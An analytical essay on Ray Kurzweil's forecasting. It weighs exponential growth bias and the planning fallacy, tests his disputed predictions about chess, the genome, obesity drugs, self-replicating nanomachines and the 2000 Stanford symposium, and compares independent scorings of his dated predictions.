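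Cannon (2011) identified the weak premise within days, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He expected them to do it with scanning technology, but scanning turned out to matter little.

Kurzweil deserves part of the credit. He wrote in his reply that much of AI had advanced "without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things, but he hoped brain research would supply "biologically inspired methods" to speed it up. It had already supplied at least one. In the introduction to LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, Manyika calls convolutional networks, the type that won the 2012 contest, "biologically inspired". But the inspiration came largely from experiments on the visual cortex of cats around 1960, and owes nothing to the exponential improvement in brain scanning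 that Kurzweil relied on.

The claim that breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted has held up well, but it never supported forecasting a late date. If nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, it may come early or late, so the forecast should be a wide range of dates. Allen and Greaves instead wrote that the Singularity would be "a very long time coming". Their forecast about 2045 could still prove correct, but it has lost its most important premise.

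### Do scientists underestimate exponential growth?

Kurzweil blames scientists' forecasts of long delays on the intuitive linear view. In 2009 remarks transcribed by the Computer History Museum (2013), he traces this view to evolution, which gave people an intuition for judging where an approaching animal will be in a moment. He says even sophisticated scientists rely on that intuition.

Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s under the name exponential growth bias. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponentially growing series by intuition. In one experiment, 90 percent of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it, as Teichman and Zamir (2022) report.

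Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give an example of such a series. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. What will it be five years later? The best prediction is about 22,000. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that people extend a series that really grows by a factor of e^b a year as if it grew by

α × e^(βb),

where β is the share of the growth rate that they take into account and α is a personal factor, often close to 1. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α = 1 and β = 0.20, a person would predict about 400 for the index. Simply adding the last year's gain five times gives 613. People can thus fall below even a linear forecast.

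The error shrinks when the same growth appears as a decline. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 21 falling series to 35 students at Utrecht, with half a minute for each series. Among those who predicted a later value, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter answered correctly. The same technological trend can often be written either way. A biologist who follows sequencing as a falling price per genome has an easier task than one who follows it as a rising number of genomes per dollar.

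Later experiments also found that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene tested 521 people, who extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* tried to reconstruct the previous five days of coronavirus cases and underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. Seeing a longer series doesn't help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

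The form of the question affects how well people estimate exponential growth. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, some participants had to say when an outbreak of 974 cases growing by 9 percent a day would reach a million. Others read that cases doubled every eight days, which makes the sum easy, because reaching a million takes about ten doublings, or eighty days. Logarithmic charts also helped the 122 volunteers in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* come much closer to the right answer.

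But logarithmic charts can also mislead readers. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, showed 95 students charts of made-up case counts for three countries. With a logarithmic scale, 96 percent picked the right future path for one of the countries, against 60 percent with an ordinary scale. When asked for a number, though, students using the ordinary scale guessed too low and those using the logarithmic scale guessed too high. Kurzweil usually presents his trends on logarithmic charts, so his readers may also guess too high.

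The evidence about specialists is thin. That experiment included 48 computer science students and 47 foreign language students. The computer science students did no better at first, although they learned more from a short lesson. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites research that found the bias even in people with an advanced mathematical education. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, however, note that mathematical knowledge did reduce the error in the experiment with 521 people. The participants in *Intuition and exponential growth* were students from outside science and engineering.

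None of these experiments asked scientists to forecast progress in their own field, with time to think and a calculator. A scientist answering off the cuff, like the laureate on Kurzweil's panel, may well share the bias. But Kurzweil and his critics disagree about whether the trend will continue, and a test of people's arithmetic can't show who is right. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students to assume that nothing would stop the trend.

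### The planning fallacy

Immersion in the details does not always make people pessimistic, since they are usually too optimistic about their own work, which they know in the most detail. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. People expect their own projects to finish sooner than similar projects usually do, because they imagine the steps of the plan and forget how often plans go wrong.

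In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students who were finishing a thesis how long they would need. On average the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could. They took 55 days on average, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

Experts make the same mistake. Kahneman once worked with a team in Israel that was writing a school course on decision making, and everyone on the team estimated that it would take between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own estimate had been as short as everyone else's, how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish the course.

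Buehler and his colleagues also found that people don't underestimate how long other people will take. This may explain why scientists can give early dates for their own projects and late ones for other people's. A researcher describing her own project, perhaps to a potential funder, has good reason to give an early date. The laureate and Watson were judging other people's work, on self-replicating machines and a diet drug, so the planning fallacy gives no reason to expect optimism from them. Kurzweil's forecast of five to ten years for the drug relied on projects already in development, whose schedules tend to slip.

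Early AI experts were optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Open Philanthropy (2016) found that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI even as a medium-term possibility, in part because they had learned from the failure of such forecasts. Their caution may have been an overcorrection, but this experience is enough to explain it without assuming that they were thinking linearly.

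### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman spent much of his career on the errors in human judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders who sense that a floor is about to give way. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to settle when each of them was right. They agreed that expert intuition is reliable only if the environment is regular enough for the same signs to reliably come before the same outcomes, and the expert has had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and fire commanders meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't. An expert's confidence doesn't show whether their intuition is reliable, since people can feel equally sure in either kind of environment.

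Scientists can't learn to date one-off breakthroughs by practice, because they lack both reliable signs and prompt feedback. The signs that came before the last breakthrough may mean nothing for the next. A scientist who makes a twenty-year forecast at 35 doesn't find out whether she was right until she is 55, and by then she may have forgotten her reasons. Surveys of AI researchers collect many intuitions of this kind, but averaging them can't supply the feedback that each researcher lacked.

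Kahneman and Klein add that a professional may have skill at some of her tasks and none at others. A biologist learns within weeks whether an experiment has worked, so over the years she gets good at predicting which will fail. Her opinion that an obstacle is real therefore deserves a lot of trust, much more than her opinion that removing it will take forty years.

Kurzweil gets prompt feedback on his metrics because he can add a new point to the chart of computing per dollar every year. But he gets no more feedback on his judgement of how much computing a milestone needs, and what else it needs, than the biologist gets on a forecast of forty years.

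### Newcomb, Rutherford and the Wrights

People who distrust scientific pessimism often cite old quotations. In 1962 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke generalized from them in what is now called Clarke's first law, which says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and "very probably wrong" when he says that it is impossible.

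One of Clarke's main examples was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who doubted that people would build useful flying machines. In October 1903 Newcomb asked whether flight might be among the problems "with which man can never cope", and the Wright brothers flew that December. Newcomb was more careful than this short quotation suggests. In 1901 he had written that carrying even one person at will "requires the discovery of some new metal or some new force", and the passage Clarke used is about known materials and machinery. But he was still wrong, because the Wrights flew with spruce, cotton cloth and a petrol engine, all of which were already known.

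Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago nine years later, in 1942. The essay *Overconfident Pessimism*, which quotes Rutherford, puts the gap at 18 years, but that is the time to the first reactor that generated electricity. Rutherford's exact wording is uncertain because he was speaking at a public meeting and newspapers reported the remark in different versions, one of which limited it to the means and knowledge then available. He was talking about firing particles at atoms one at a time, which uses more energy than it releases. Physicists did not discover the reaction that reactors use, the splitting of uranium by neutrons, until 1938.

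Newcomb argued that a flying machine's weight would grow faster than its wing area as it got bigger, and Rutherford reasoned from the energy an experiment consumed. Neither projected the current rate of progress in a straight line. Both went wrong by assuming the approach they had analysed was the only one, and Allen and Greaves made much the same mistake about AI.

The anecdote that best fits scientists' pessimism is about Wilbur Wright. In a 1908 speech, quoted in the same essay, he confessed to having told his brother Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years". They flew two years after that remark. Wilbur had been immersed in the problem and was discouraged by that summer's glider tests. He overestimated how long his own project would take, so the planning fallacy isn't universal. But he was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier, and in Orville's version the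 figure was a thousand years.

Even if the quotations are accurate, they can't show how often pessimistic scientists are wrong. That rate is the number of pessimistic forecasts that failed divided by the total number scientists made, and a collection of famous failures gives only the first number. Ten failures could come from twelve forecasts or from ten thousand. Correct pessimistic forecasts are also less likely to be quoted, because when a scientist says something won't happen for fifty years and it doesn't, no event reminds anyone of the remark.

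Someone could just as easily list scientists' forecasts that proved too optimistic. In 1955, for example, the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Seventy-one years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. Calculating an error rate would require collecting every dated forecast that the scientists in a field made during some period, including forgotten ones, and counting separately those that haven't yet come due.

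## Five disputes Kurzweil cites, and how each turned out

Kurzweil lists his own examples of experts who expected too little progress. He chose the cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts are wrong, and the same is true of the famous remarks about flight and atomic power. But each case concerns a definite event, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Chess

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil writes that Garry Kasparov, the world champion, "scorned the pathetic state of computer chess in 1992". Computers kept doubling in power every year, and one beat Kasparov five years later. But Kasparov's scorn was for the programs of 1992, and Kurzweil doesn't quote him making a forecast about later ones.

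Kasparov had made an earlier forecast that turned out to be wrong. At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, someone asked him whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He replied "No way," according to Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built the chess machine Deep Thought. A few hundred players held the grandmaster title, most of them much weaker than Kasparov. Deep Thought beat one of them, Bent Larsen, in November 1988.

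Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in 1998, as O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, reports. The forecast dates from his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, published in 1990. IBM's Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought, beat Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. An error of one year is excellent, but some specialists had given even earlier dates:

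| Forecaster | Method | Machine champion | Compared with 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | expert judgement | by 1967 | 30 years early |
| David Levy, 1986 | trend in programs' ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 43 specialists and strong players, 1989 | expert judgement, mean | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Jim Adams, 1990 | expert judgement | by 1994 | 3 years early |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | trend extrapolation | 1998 | 1 year late |

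Levy's date and the 1989 poll appear in a book by Levy and Monty Newborn, which Whitley (1993) summarised for an internet discussion group. Levy, a Scottish chess master, extended a graph of programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985. The poll took place at the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton. Its mean covers only the "finite" answers, so it leaves out anyone who answered "never". A few very late answers can also pull a mean later. For example, if forty people say 2000 and three say 2070, the mean is 2005. The typical respondent may therefore have been closer to the actual date than the table suggests.

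Adams, of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave his forecast in Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990), a few months after Kasparov had beaten that machine.

In 1968 Levy had bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978; the researchers had been too optimistic. But in 1986 he expected a machine to be champion by 1994, because he now had a trend to go by.

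Chess suits trend extrapolation unusually well, because the metric and the milestone are on the same scale. A player's rating R predicts her average score per game against an opponent rated S:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^((S − R)/400)).

In 1989 Deep Thought's rating was about 2,550 and Kasparov's was close to 2,800, so by the formula the machine would be expected to score 19 percent of the points against him. A forecaster mainly had to estimate how fast the gap was closing. If programs gained forty points a year, they would close it in about six years.

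The machines' speed also grew about as fast as Kurzweil says. Deep Thought examined roughly 700,000 positions a second and Deep Blue about 200 million, which is eight doublings in eight years. But some of the increase came because IBM paid for hundreds of custom chips working in parallel. Programs on ordinary computers lagged. In the Harvard Cup, a contest between grandmasters and commercial programs, the machines won 9 percent of the games in 1989, and humans were still consistently winning the event six years later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computers Move Closer To Checkmating Humans*.

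Deep Blue won a single six-game match by one point, and IBM then retired it. Kasparov and his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, drew matches with other programs in 2002 and 2003, and Kramnik lost one by a clear margin in 2006. If the people polled in Edmonton were thinking of a machine that no champion could hold to a draw, their mean prediction of 2005 was almost exactly right. But Kurzweil was closer on the event he predicted, a computer's first match victory over the champion.

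### The human genome

Kurzweil tells several versions of the genome story. In the 2005 book, biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the rest to take a century or longer. *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview with the business writer Tom Peters's organisation, gives one ten-thousandth as the total transcribed by 1989. In the version O'Keefe reports, the critics called the goal impossible after seven years, when only 1 percent was done. In 2017 Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that critics at that point had predicted 700 years, "just like we said".

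The numbers fit together better than the stories do. Suppose laboratories read one ten-thousandth of the genome in the first year and double their output every year. After n years they have read

(2ⁿ − 1)/10,000

of it. That gives 1.3 percent after seven years and the whole genome after a little more than thirteen.

The biochemists in the 2005 version expected exponential growth, or something close to it, rather than linear progress, but at far too low a rate. Sequencing a constant ten-thousandth of the genome each year would take 10,000 years. Anyone who said a century was expecting the average pace to be a hundred times faster, which requires output to grow by about 7 percent a year throughout. Kurzweil half concedes this by writing that they allowed for "reasonable anticipated advances".

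He doesn't name any of them. The best-known scientific opponents of the project, such as the Utah biochemist Martin Rechsteiner and the Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis, mainly argued that it would take money from better research and that most of the sequence would be of little use. Some biochemists may well have said "a century" in conversation, but the experts who planned the work didn't forecast that.

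Their forecast dates from 1988, when a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the biochemist Bruce Alberts, recommended spending $200 million a year for about fifteen years. The committee wanted the early money spent on mapping the chromosomes and making sequencing several times more efficient, with most of the sequencing left until later. The Human Genome Project formally began in October 1990 with a target of 2005 and was declared complete in April 2003.

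The committee was therefore about two years too pessimistic. Its plan relied on the tools improving, which is the assumption Kurzweil says scientists fail to make. James Watson, Kurzweil's main example of a linear thinker, was a member of the committee and later ran the project's office at the National Institutes of Health.

Kurzweil's figure of 1 percent after seven years is roughly right. The public project had finished about 3 percent by the spring of 1998, seven and a half years in. The figure was low partly because the plan put the maps first, so dividing it by the years elapsed would have underestimated the pace of the main work.

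The amount sequenced also didn't double steadily every year. In May 1998 Craig Venter announced that his new company would sequence the genome by 2001. The public laboratories bought faster machines, and by June 2000 they had a rough draft of about 90 percent. Going from 3 to 90 percent in two years takes almost five doublings, or one every five months. Part of the gain came from accepting a lower standard for the draft, and much of the rest came from competition and money.

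Over a longer period, the growth was slower than Kurzweil's rule. GenBank, the public database of sequences from all species, grew from about 51 million letters at the end of 1990 to 11 billion at the end of 2000, doubling every fifteen or sixteen months. The prices Kurzweil cited also changed more slowly than he claimed. He told the Peters interviewer that the cost of reading one letter had halved every year, from ten dollars in 1990 to a penny. But over the roughly fifteen years to the interview, that drop means the cost halved about every eighteen months. If it had halved every year, it would have fallen to about 0.03 cents.

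At one doubling every eighteen months, the thirteen doublings from a ten-thousandth to the whole genome take nearly twenty years instead of thirteen.

The 2003 sequence left out about 8 percent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't put in order. Researchers filled in nearly all of the missing part only in 2022, so by that strict standard the committee was seventeen years too optimistic. Venter, a specialist forecasting an exponential trend in his own field, was also slightly too optimistic. He predicted at Monterey that sequencing a genome would cost $1,000 within a decade, but the cost didn't fall that far until around 2015, a few years late.

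### Watson's diet drug

Kurzweil based his answer to Watson on an experiment in mice. A group led by C. Ronald Kahn at the Joslin Diabetes Center in Boston bred mice whose fat cells lacked the receptor for insulin, the hormone that prompts those cells to store fat. The mice ate as much as ordinary mice but had at least 50 percent less fat and lived about 18 percent longer. The paper on their lifespan appeared in January 2003, a few weeks before the Monterey conference.

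Kurzweil calls the target the "fat insulin receptor gene", but muscle and liver cells use the same gene to respond to insulin. Blocking it throughout the body causes severe diabetes, so a drug would have to act only on fat cells. Breeders can limit the block to fat cells in a mouse before it is born, but a doctor can't do that with an ordinary pill.

Even a perfectly targeted drug might have been harmful. In 2016 Kahn's laboratory reported that mice lost most of their fat tissue and developed diabetes and fatty livers after a newer technique removed the receptor from their fat cells more completely and selectively. Fat that can't go into fat cells ends up in other organs. People born with almost no fat tissue have the same problems. No drug that blocks the insulin receptor in fat has reached the market.

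The drugs that did transform the treatment of obesity work by making people eat less, whereas Watson and Kurzweil were discussing a drug that would let people eat freely and stay thin. Semaglutide, which US regulators approved for weight loss in 2021, imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. In its main trial, people lost an average of 15 percent of their weight in sixteen months. Tirzepatide, approved in 2023, imitates a second hormone as well, and people on the highest dose lost about 21 percent.

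On a looser reading, Watson's drug already exists. Semaglutide reduces appetite, so a person taking it can eat as much as she wants. If that counts, the drug arrived in 2021, eight years after the end of Kurzweil's range and 32 years before Watson's date. A generous judge could even count liraglutide, an older and weaker drug of the same type that regulators approved for obesity in December 2014, in which case Kurzweil would have missed by about a year.

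On the strict reading, Kurzweil missed his 2013 deadline, and Watson's date of 2053 is still 27 years away. If a drug that blocks fat storage without reducing appetite arrives before 2033, the midpoint between the two dates, Kurzweil's prediction will have been closer than Watson's.

Such a drug is at least in sight, and it may use the technique Kurzweil named, RNA interference, in which short strands of RNA silence a chosen gene. He expected obesity drugs of this kind to enter regulatory trials within several years, but regulators did not approve the first RNA-interference drug for any disease, a treatment for a rare nerve disorder, until 2018. The main difficulty was getting the strands into the right cells. Chemists solved this first for the liver, and fat tissue proved harder.

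At the start of 2026, two American companies, Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals and Wave Life Sciences, had RNA-interference drugs for obesity in early human trials. Both were testing drugs that silence INHBE, a liver gene whose product slows the breakdown of fat, and Arrowhead was also testing one that silences a gene in fat cells. Wave had reported that a single injection reduced deep abdominal fat by about 9 percent in three months. Nobody has yet shown that such drugs can match semaglutide for weight loss, and no regulator has approved one.

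Kurzweil identified a promising technique and a real way of reducing fat, but he was wrong about how long it takes to turn a result in mice into a medicine. Drug developers know this from experience, since most of the candidates they take into human trials fail.

### Self-replicating machines

Kurzweil expected engineers to build self-replicating machines on the molecular scale within twenty-five years, by 2025, but nobody has built one. The Nobel laureate expected it to take a hundred years, until about 2100.

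In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines a few hundred nanometres across or smaller that would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into place. An assembler that could make anything could also make another assembler.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, explained in *Scientific American* in 2001 why copying matters so much. If one assembler placed a billion atoms a second, it would need

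6 × 10²³ / 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds,

or about 19 million years, to produce a few grams of material. But if it consisted of a billion atoms and could copy itself every second, there would be 2⁶⁰, about a billion billion, after one minute. Together they could do the same job in less than a thousandth of a second. Smalley plainly understood exponential growth. He just didn't think anyone could build the first machine.

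He gave two reasons. The first, which he called "fat fingers", was that a machine controlling a chemical reaction would have to hold every atom near the reaction, not just the one being added. This would take many tiny fingers, which are themselves made of atoms and wouldn't fit into the space. The second, "sticky fingers", was that atoms would bond to the manipulator and wouldn't come off at the right moment.

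Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a tool carries a reactive molecule to a chosen spot, where the molecule reacts through ordinary chemistry. The ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell, shows that a molecular machine can assemble complicated products by following a program.

The two men debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes work, but said that they need water and so can't make materials such as steel and silicon. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they didn't work that way. Drexler answered that they would work without liquid, using rigid parts to bring molecules together, much as a factory uses conveyors and robot arms.

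Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since molecular assembly in nature works without them. But Smalley's question about chemistry exposed a gap in Drexler's case. Bacteria copy themselves using ribosomes, so self-replicating molecular systems are possible, but this doesn't prove that a dry, rigid, general-purpose version is possible or show when someone will build one.

Richard Jones, a British physicist, raised a different objection in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). At the scale of a few nanometres, heat makes everything shake, surfaces stick together, and water behaves like thick syrup. Living cells exploit these conditions with floppy molecules that change shape when jostled. Drexler's gears and bearings would have to resist these conditions. Jones thought nanotechnology would do better to imitate biology.

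A short calculation shows what is at stake. The typical distance by which heat shakes a part is

x = √(k_B T/s),

where k_B T is the thermal energy, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and s is the part's stiffness. At 10 newtons per metre the part wobbles by 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, which is accurate enough to choose where a molecule goes. If it is a hundred times less stiff it wobbles by 0.2 nanometres, more than a whole bond. Drexler's answer was therefore to build with diamond-like materials, which are extremely stiff. Jones asked whether such tiny parts would keep their shape, since atoms at a surface tend to rearrange themselves, and how anyone would build the first ones.

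In 2006 a National Research Council committee reviewed the field at the request of the US Congress. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such manufacturing would reach, and recommended experiments. This expert judgement was more defensible than the laureate's forecast of a hundred years or Kurzweil's forecast of twenty-five.

Researchers have since made progress, mostly using the kind of approach Jones favoured. In 2013 a group led by David Leigh in Manchester built a molecule that joined three amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does, but it took about twelve hours to add each one. A bacterial ribosome adds about twenty a second, nearly a million times faster.

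The closest thing to a self-replicating device comes from New York University. In 2017 a team including Nadrian Seeman and Paul Chaikin reported tiny rafts of folded DNA that served as templates for more rafts. Each cycle of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light doubled their number, and 24 cycles produced more than seven million copies.

These rafts are nanoscale, designed by people, and able to replicate, so the laureate's words, taken literally, were arguably wrong by more than eighty years. But researchers had to supply ready-made DNA strands and drive every cycle from outside. Such rafts can't run loose and consume the environment, which was the danger the panel was discussing.

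Kurzweil's date for a machine that could do that has passed. His forecast will still have been closer than the laureate's if such a machine appears before about 2062, halfway between their two dates. But the laureate gave his forecast to dismiss safety worries, and so far nobody who took his advice has come to harm. In 2005 Kurzweil also expected nanotechnology to make "almost any physical product" from cheap raw materials in the 2020s. In *Worth's* debate, discussed below, he predicted robots the size of blood cells in the 2030s.

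### The Stanford poll

Kurzweil often repeats his story about the Stanford conference that met after his 1999 forecast and put human-level AI a century or more away. He has told it to the Council on Foreign Relations, in the panel discussion published as Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, and in the interview Bessemer's *AI escape velocity*, among other places. The details vary:

| Year and source | Who attended | When they expected human-level AI | Share who said never |
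|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Worth | AI experts | in hundreds of years, if ever | 25 percent |
| 2017, Council on Foreign Relations | AI experts | in hundreds of years | 25 percent |
| 2024, Bessemer | AI experts "from all over the world" | in a hundred years | not given |
| 2025, *Ray Kurzweil* | several hundred AI experts | in a hundred years | about 20 percent, by implication |

In the version he gave BBC Science Focus, a thousand people attended. In 2016 he said "we took a poll", which suggests some kind of count.

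The event he describes is almost certainly "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", a symposium held at Stanford on 1 April 2000. It matches his story in place, year and occasion. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised it in response to Kurzweil's book and a similar one by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

It wasn't a conference of AI experts, however. The announcement forwarded by Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, describes an afternoon event, "free and open to the public". Seven organisations sponsored it, including Stanford's computer science department, a television channel and the business school's Futurist Club. Besides Kurzweil, Moravec and Hofstadter, the participants were:

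- Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems;
- John Holland and John Koza, who had invented ways of evolving computer programs;
- Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist;
- Frank Drake, an astronomer who searched for extraterrestrial intelligence;
- Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*.

The audience numbered 700 or 800, according to Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000). This fits Kurzweil's "several hundred" and perhaps his "thousand", but they were members of the public. An audience member using the name csy described a crowd of "the old and the young" and an overflow room that was also full in *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, a report for the technology site Slashdot.

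The 25 percent who said "never" also could not have come from the panel. Hofstadter told the audience that he had deliberately left out people who thought machine intelligence was impossible. csy noted that all the speakers thought intelligent machines would eventually be possible, though they differed widely over when.

Holland was the most sceptical. He expected machine intelligence to come eventually, but not by 2100, because software had not kept pace with hardware. He argued that faster computers alone wouldn't be enough for the board game Go, which has far more possible positions than chess. He also said that predictions thirty years ahead had always been wrong unless a strong theory supported them. This is a serious expert argument for the hundred-year view.

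Koza's objection concerned computing power. According to notes by Craig Kaplan in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Koza estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, an amount he called a "brain-second". His evolved programs had begun to match human results on some problems once he gave them between one and three brain-seconds of computing. Evolving something like a whole mind would therefore take vastly more. Kurzweil's trend removes that kind of shortage, but it doesn't supply the theory missing in Holland's case.

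Kelly doubted that "human level" was the right target. In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, his version of the talk on The Technium, he compares AIs to "artificial aliens" and notes that a calculator already beats everyone in the room at arithmetic. If machine minds have different strengths and weaknesses from human ones, there is no single date when they catch up.

Moravec, however, largely agreed with Kurzweil. In the transcript of his talk on organism.earth, he describes four generations of robots, the last of which would be able to reason, and expects this to take "thirty, forty years even". He adds that all the speakers have been discussing about the same time scale. Kurzweil's claim in 2025 that he was the only person there who expected human-level AI by 2029 may be correct for that exact year, but Moravec, another main speaker, expected something similar between about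 2030 and 2040. Kurzweil also found friendlier experts elsewhere. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* describes a "sympathetic audience" at a Carnegie Mellon event for his forecast of machines as intelligent as people by 2030.

None of the accounts by attendees mentions a poll about when AI would arrive. A reader who replied to csy's report recalled shows of hands about nanotechnology. Joy asked whether it favoured attack or defence, and about half the hall said attack and about a third said defence. Merkle then asked who thought the question needed more study, and more than two-thirds raised their hands.

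Somebody may also have asked about AI without any of these writers recording it. The symposium was filmed, and Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* announced that the recording was on the web, so watching it could settle the matter. But even a real show of hands would have measured the opinion of a self-selected crowd in Palo Alto. Documented surveys of AI researchers, which began a few years later, are much better evidence of what the field believed.

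A forecast of a hundred years from 2000 now looks far too late. A computer beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, sixteen years after Holland used the game to show what faster hardware couldn't do. The winning program, AlphaGo, needed new learning methods as well as faster chips, so Holland was right about the obstacle, but it was overcome sooner than he expected. If machines reach human level before about 2064, Kurzweil will have been nearer than anyone who said 2100. Kurzweil's mistake was to describe a public debate, in which at least one leading roboticist broadly agreed with him, as a vote of the world's AI experts against him.

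## How Kurzweil's own dated predictions have scored

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has chapters set in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Each describes its year in the present tense, which makes the predictions unusually easy to check. Several people have scored his predictions, mostly those for 2009 and 2019, and their results range from 7 to 94 percent correct.

### The scorings

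In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 for that year, so seven were too few to judge him by. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, gives Kurzweil's own tally in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Kurzweil rated 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102, or 94 percent. He rated another 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off, and 1, which he had meant as a joke, wrong.

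Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the predictions one by one. He now counted 147: 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His admirers still repeat the 86 percent he graded correct or essentially correct, often as his accuracy in general. But that figure is his own assessment of the predictions in one chapter about one year.

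To get independent judgments, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false (*Assessing Kurzweil*, 2013). A second group, recruited through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works, gave much harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong did the same for the 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement. He told them to ignore the pandemic that had just begun. According to Slashdot, 52 percent of their ratings were an outright "false".

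In 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu found that 7 percent of the predictions on Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions had come true, the lowest figure anyone has produced. He checked that list because an article had cited it to support the 86 percent figure.

| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
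| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | various | Wikipedia's list | 7% | not given |

Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019 come from the same book, so the fall from 42 to 24 percent is fair evidence that he predicts less accurately twenty years ahead than ten. But different people rated each set, and even the two groups that rated the 2009 predictions disagreed by 12 points.

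Rennie gave no percentage. He complained that Kurzweil's clearest successes were seldom original and that most of the other predictions had too many loopholes to test. By 1987, for example, the French were already using almost three million terminals on the Minitel network to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers, though Kurzweil's admirers credit him with foreseeing the online society in 1990. When Kurzweil objected to the article, he focused heavily on the word "foolproof", which an editor had inserted without Rennie's knowledge.

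Kurzweil has a better answer to critics who pick out a handful of failures. He says one commentator listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and left out almost all of the 127 that Kurzweil counts as right. *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) records him using the same total against a Forbes article that called his 2009 predictions mostly inaccurate. However, selection bias can't explain Armstrong's results, because his volunteers worked from the whole set of predictions.

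### Why the scores differ so much

Most of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' comes from how he interprets his own predictions, and only a small part comes from his credit for near misses. Without the 12 predictions he rated "essentially correct," he would still score himself at 78 percent, against 42 percent from the volunteers.

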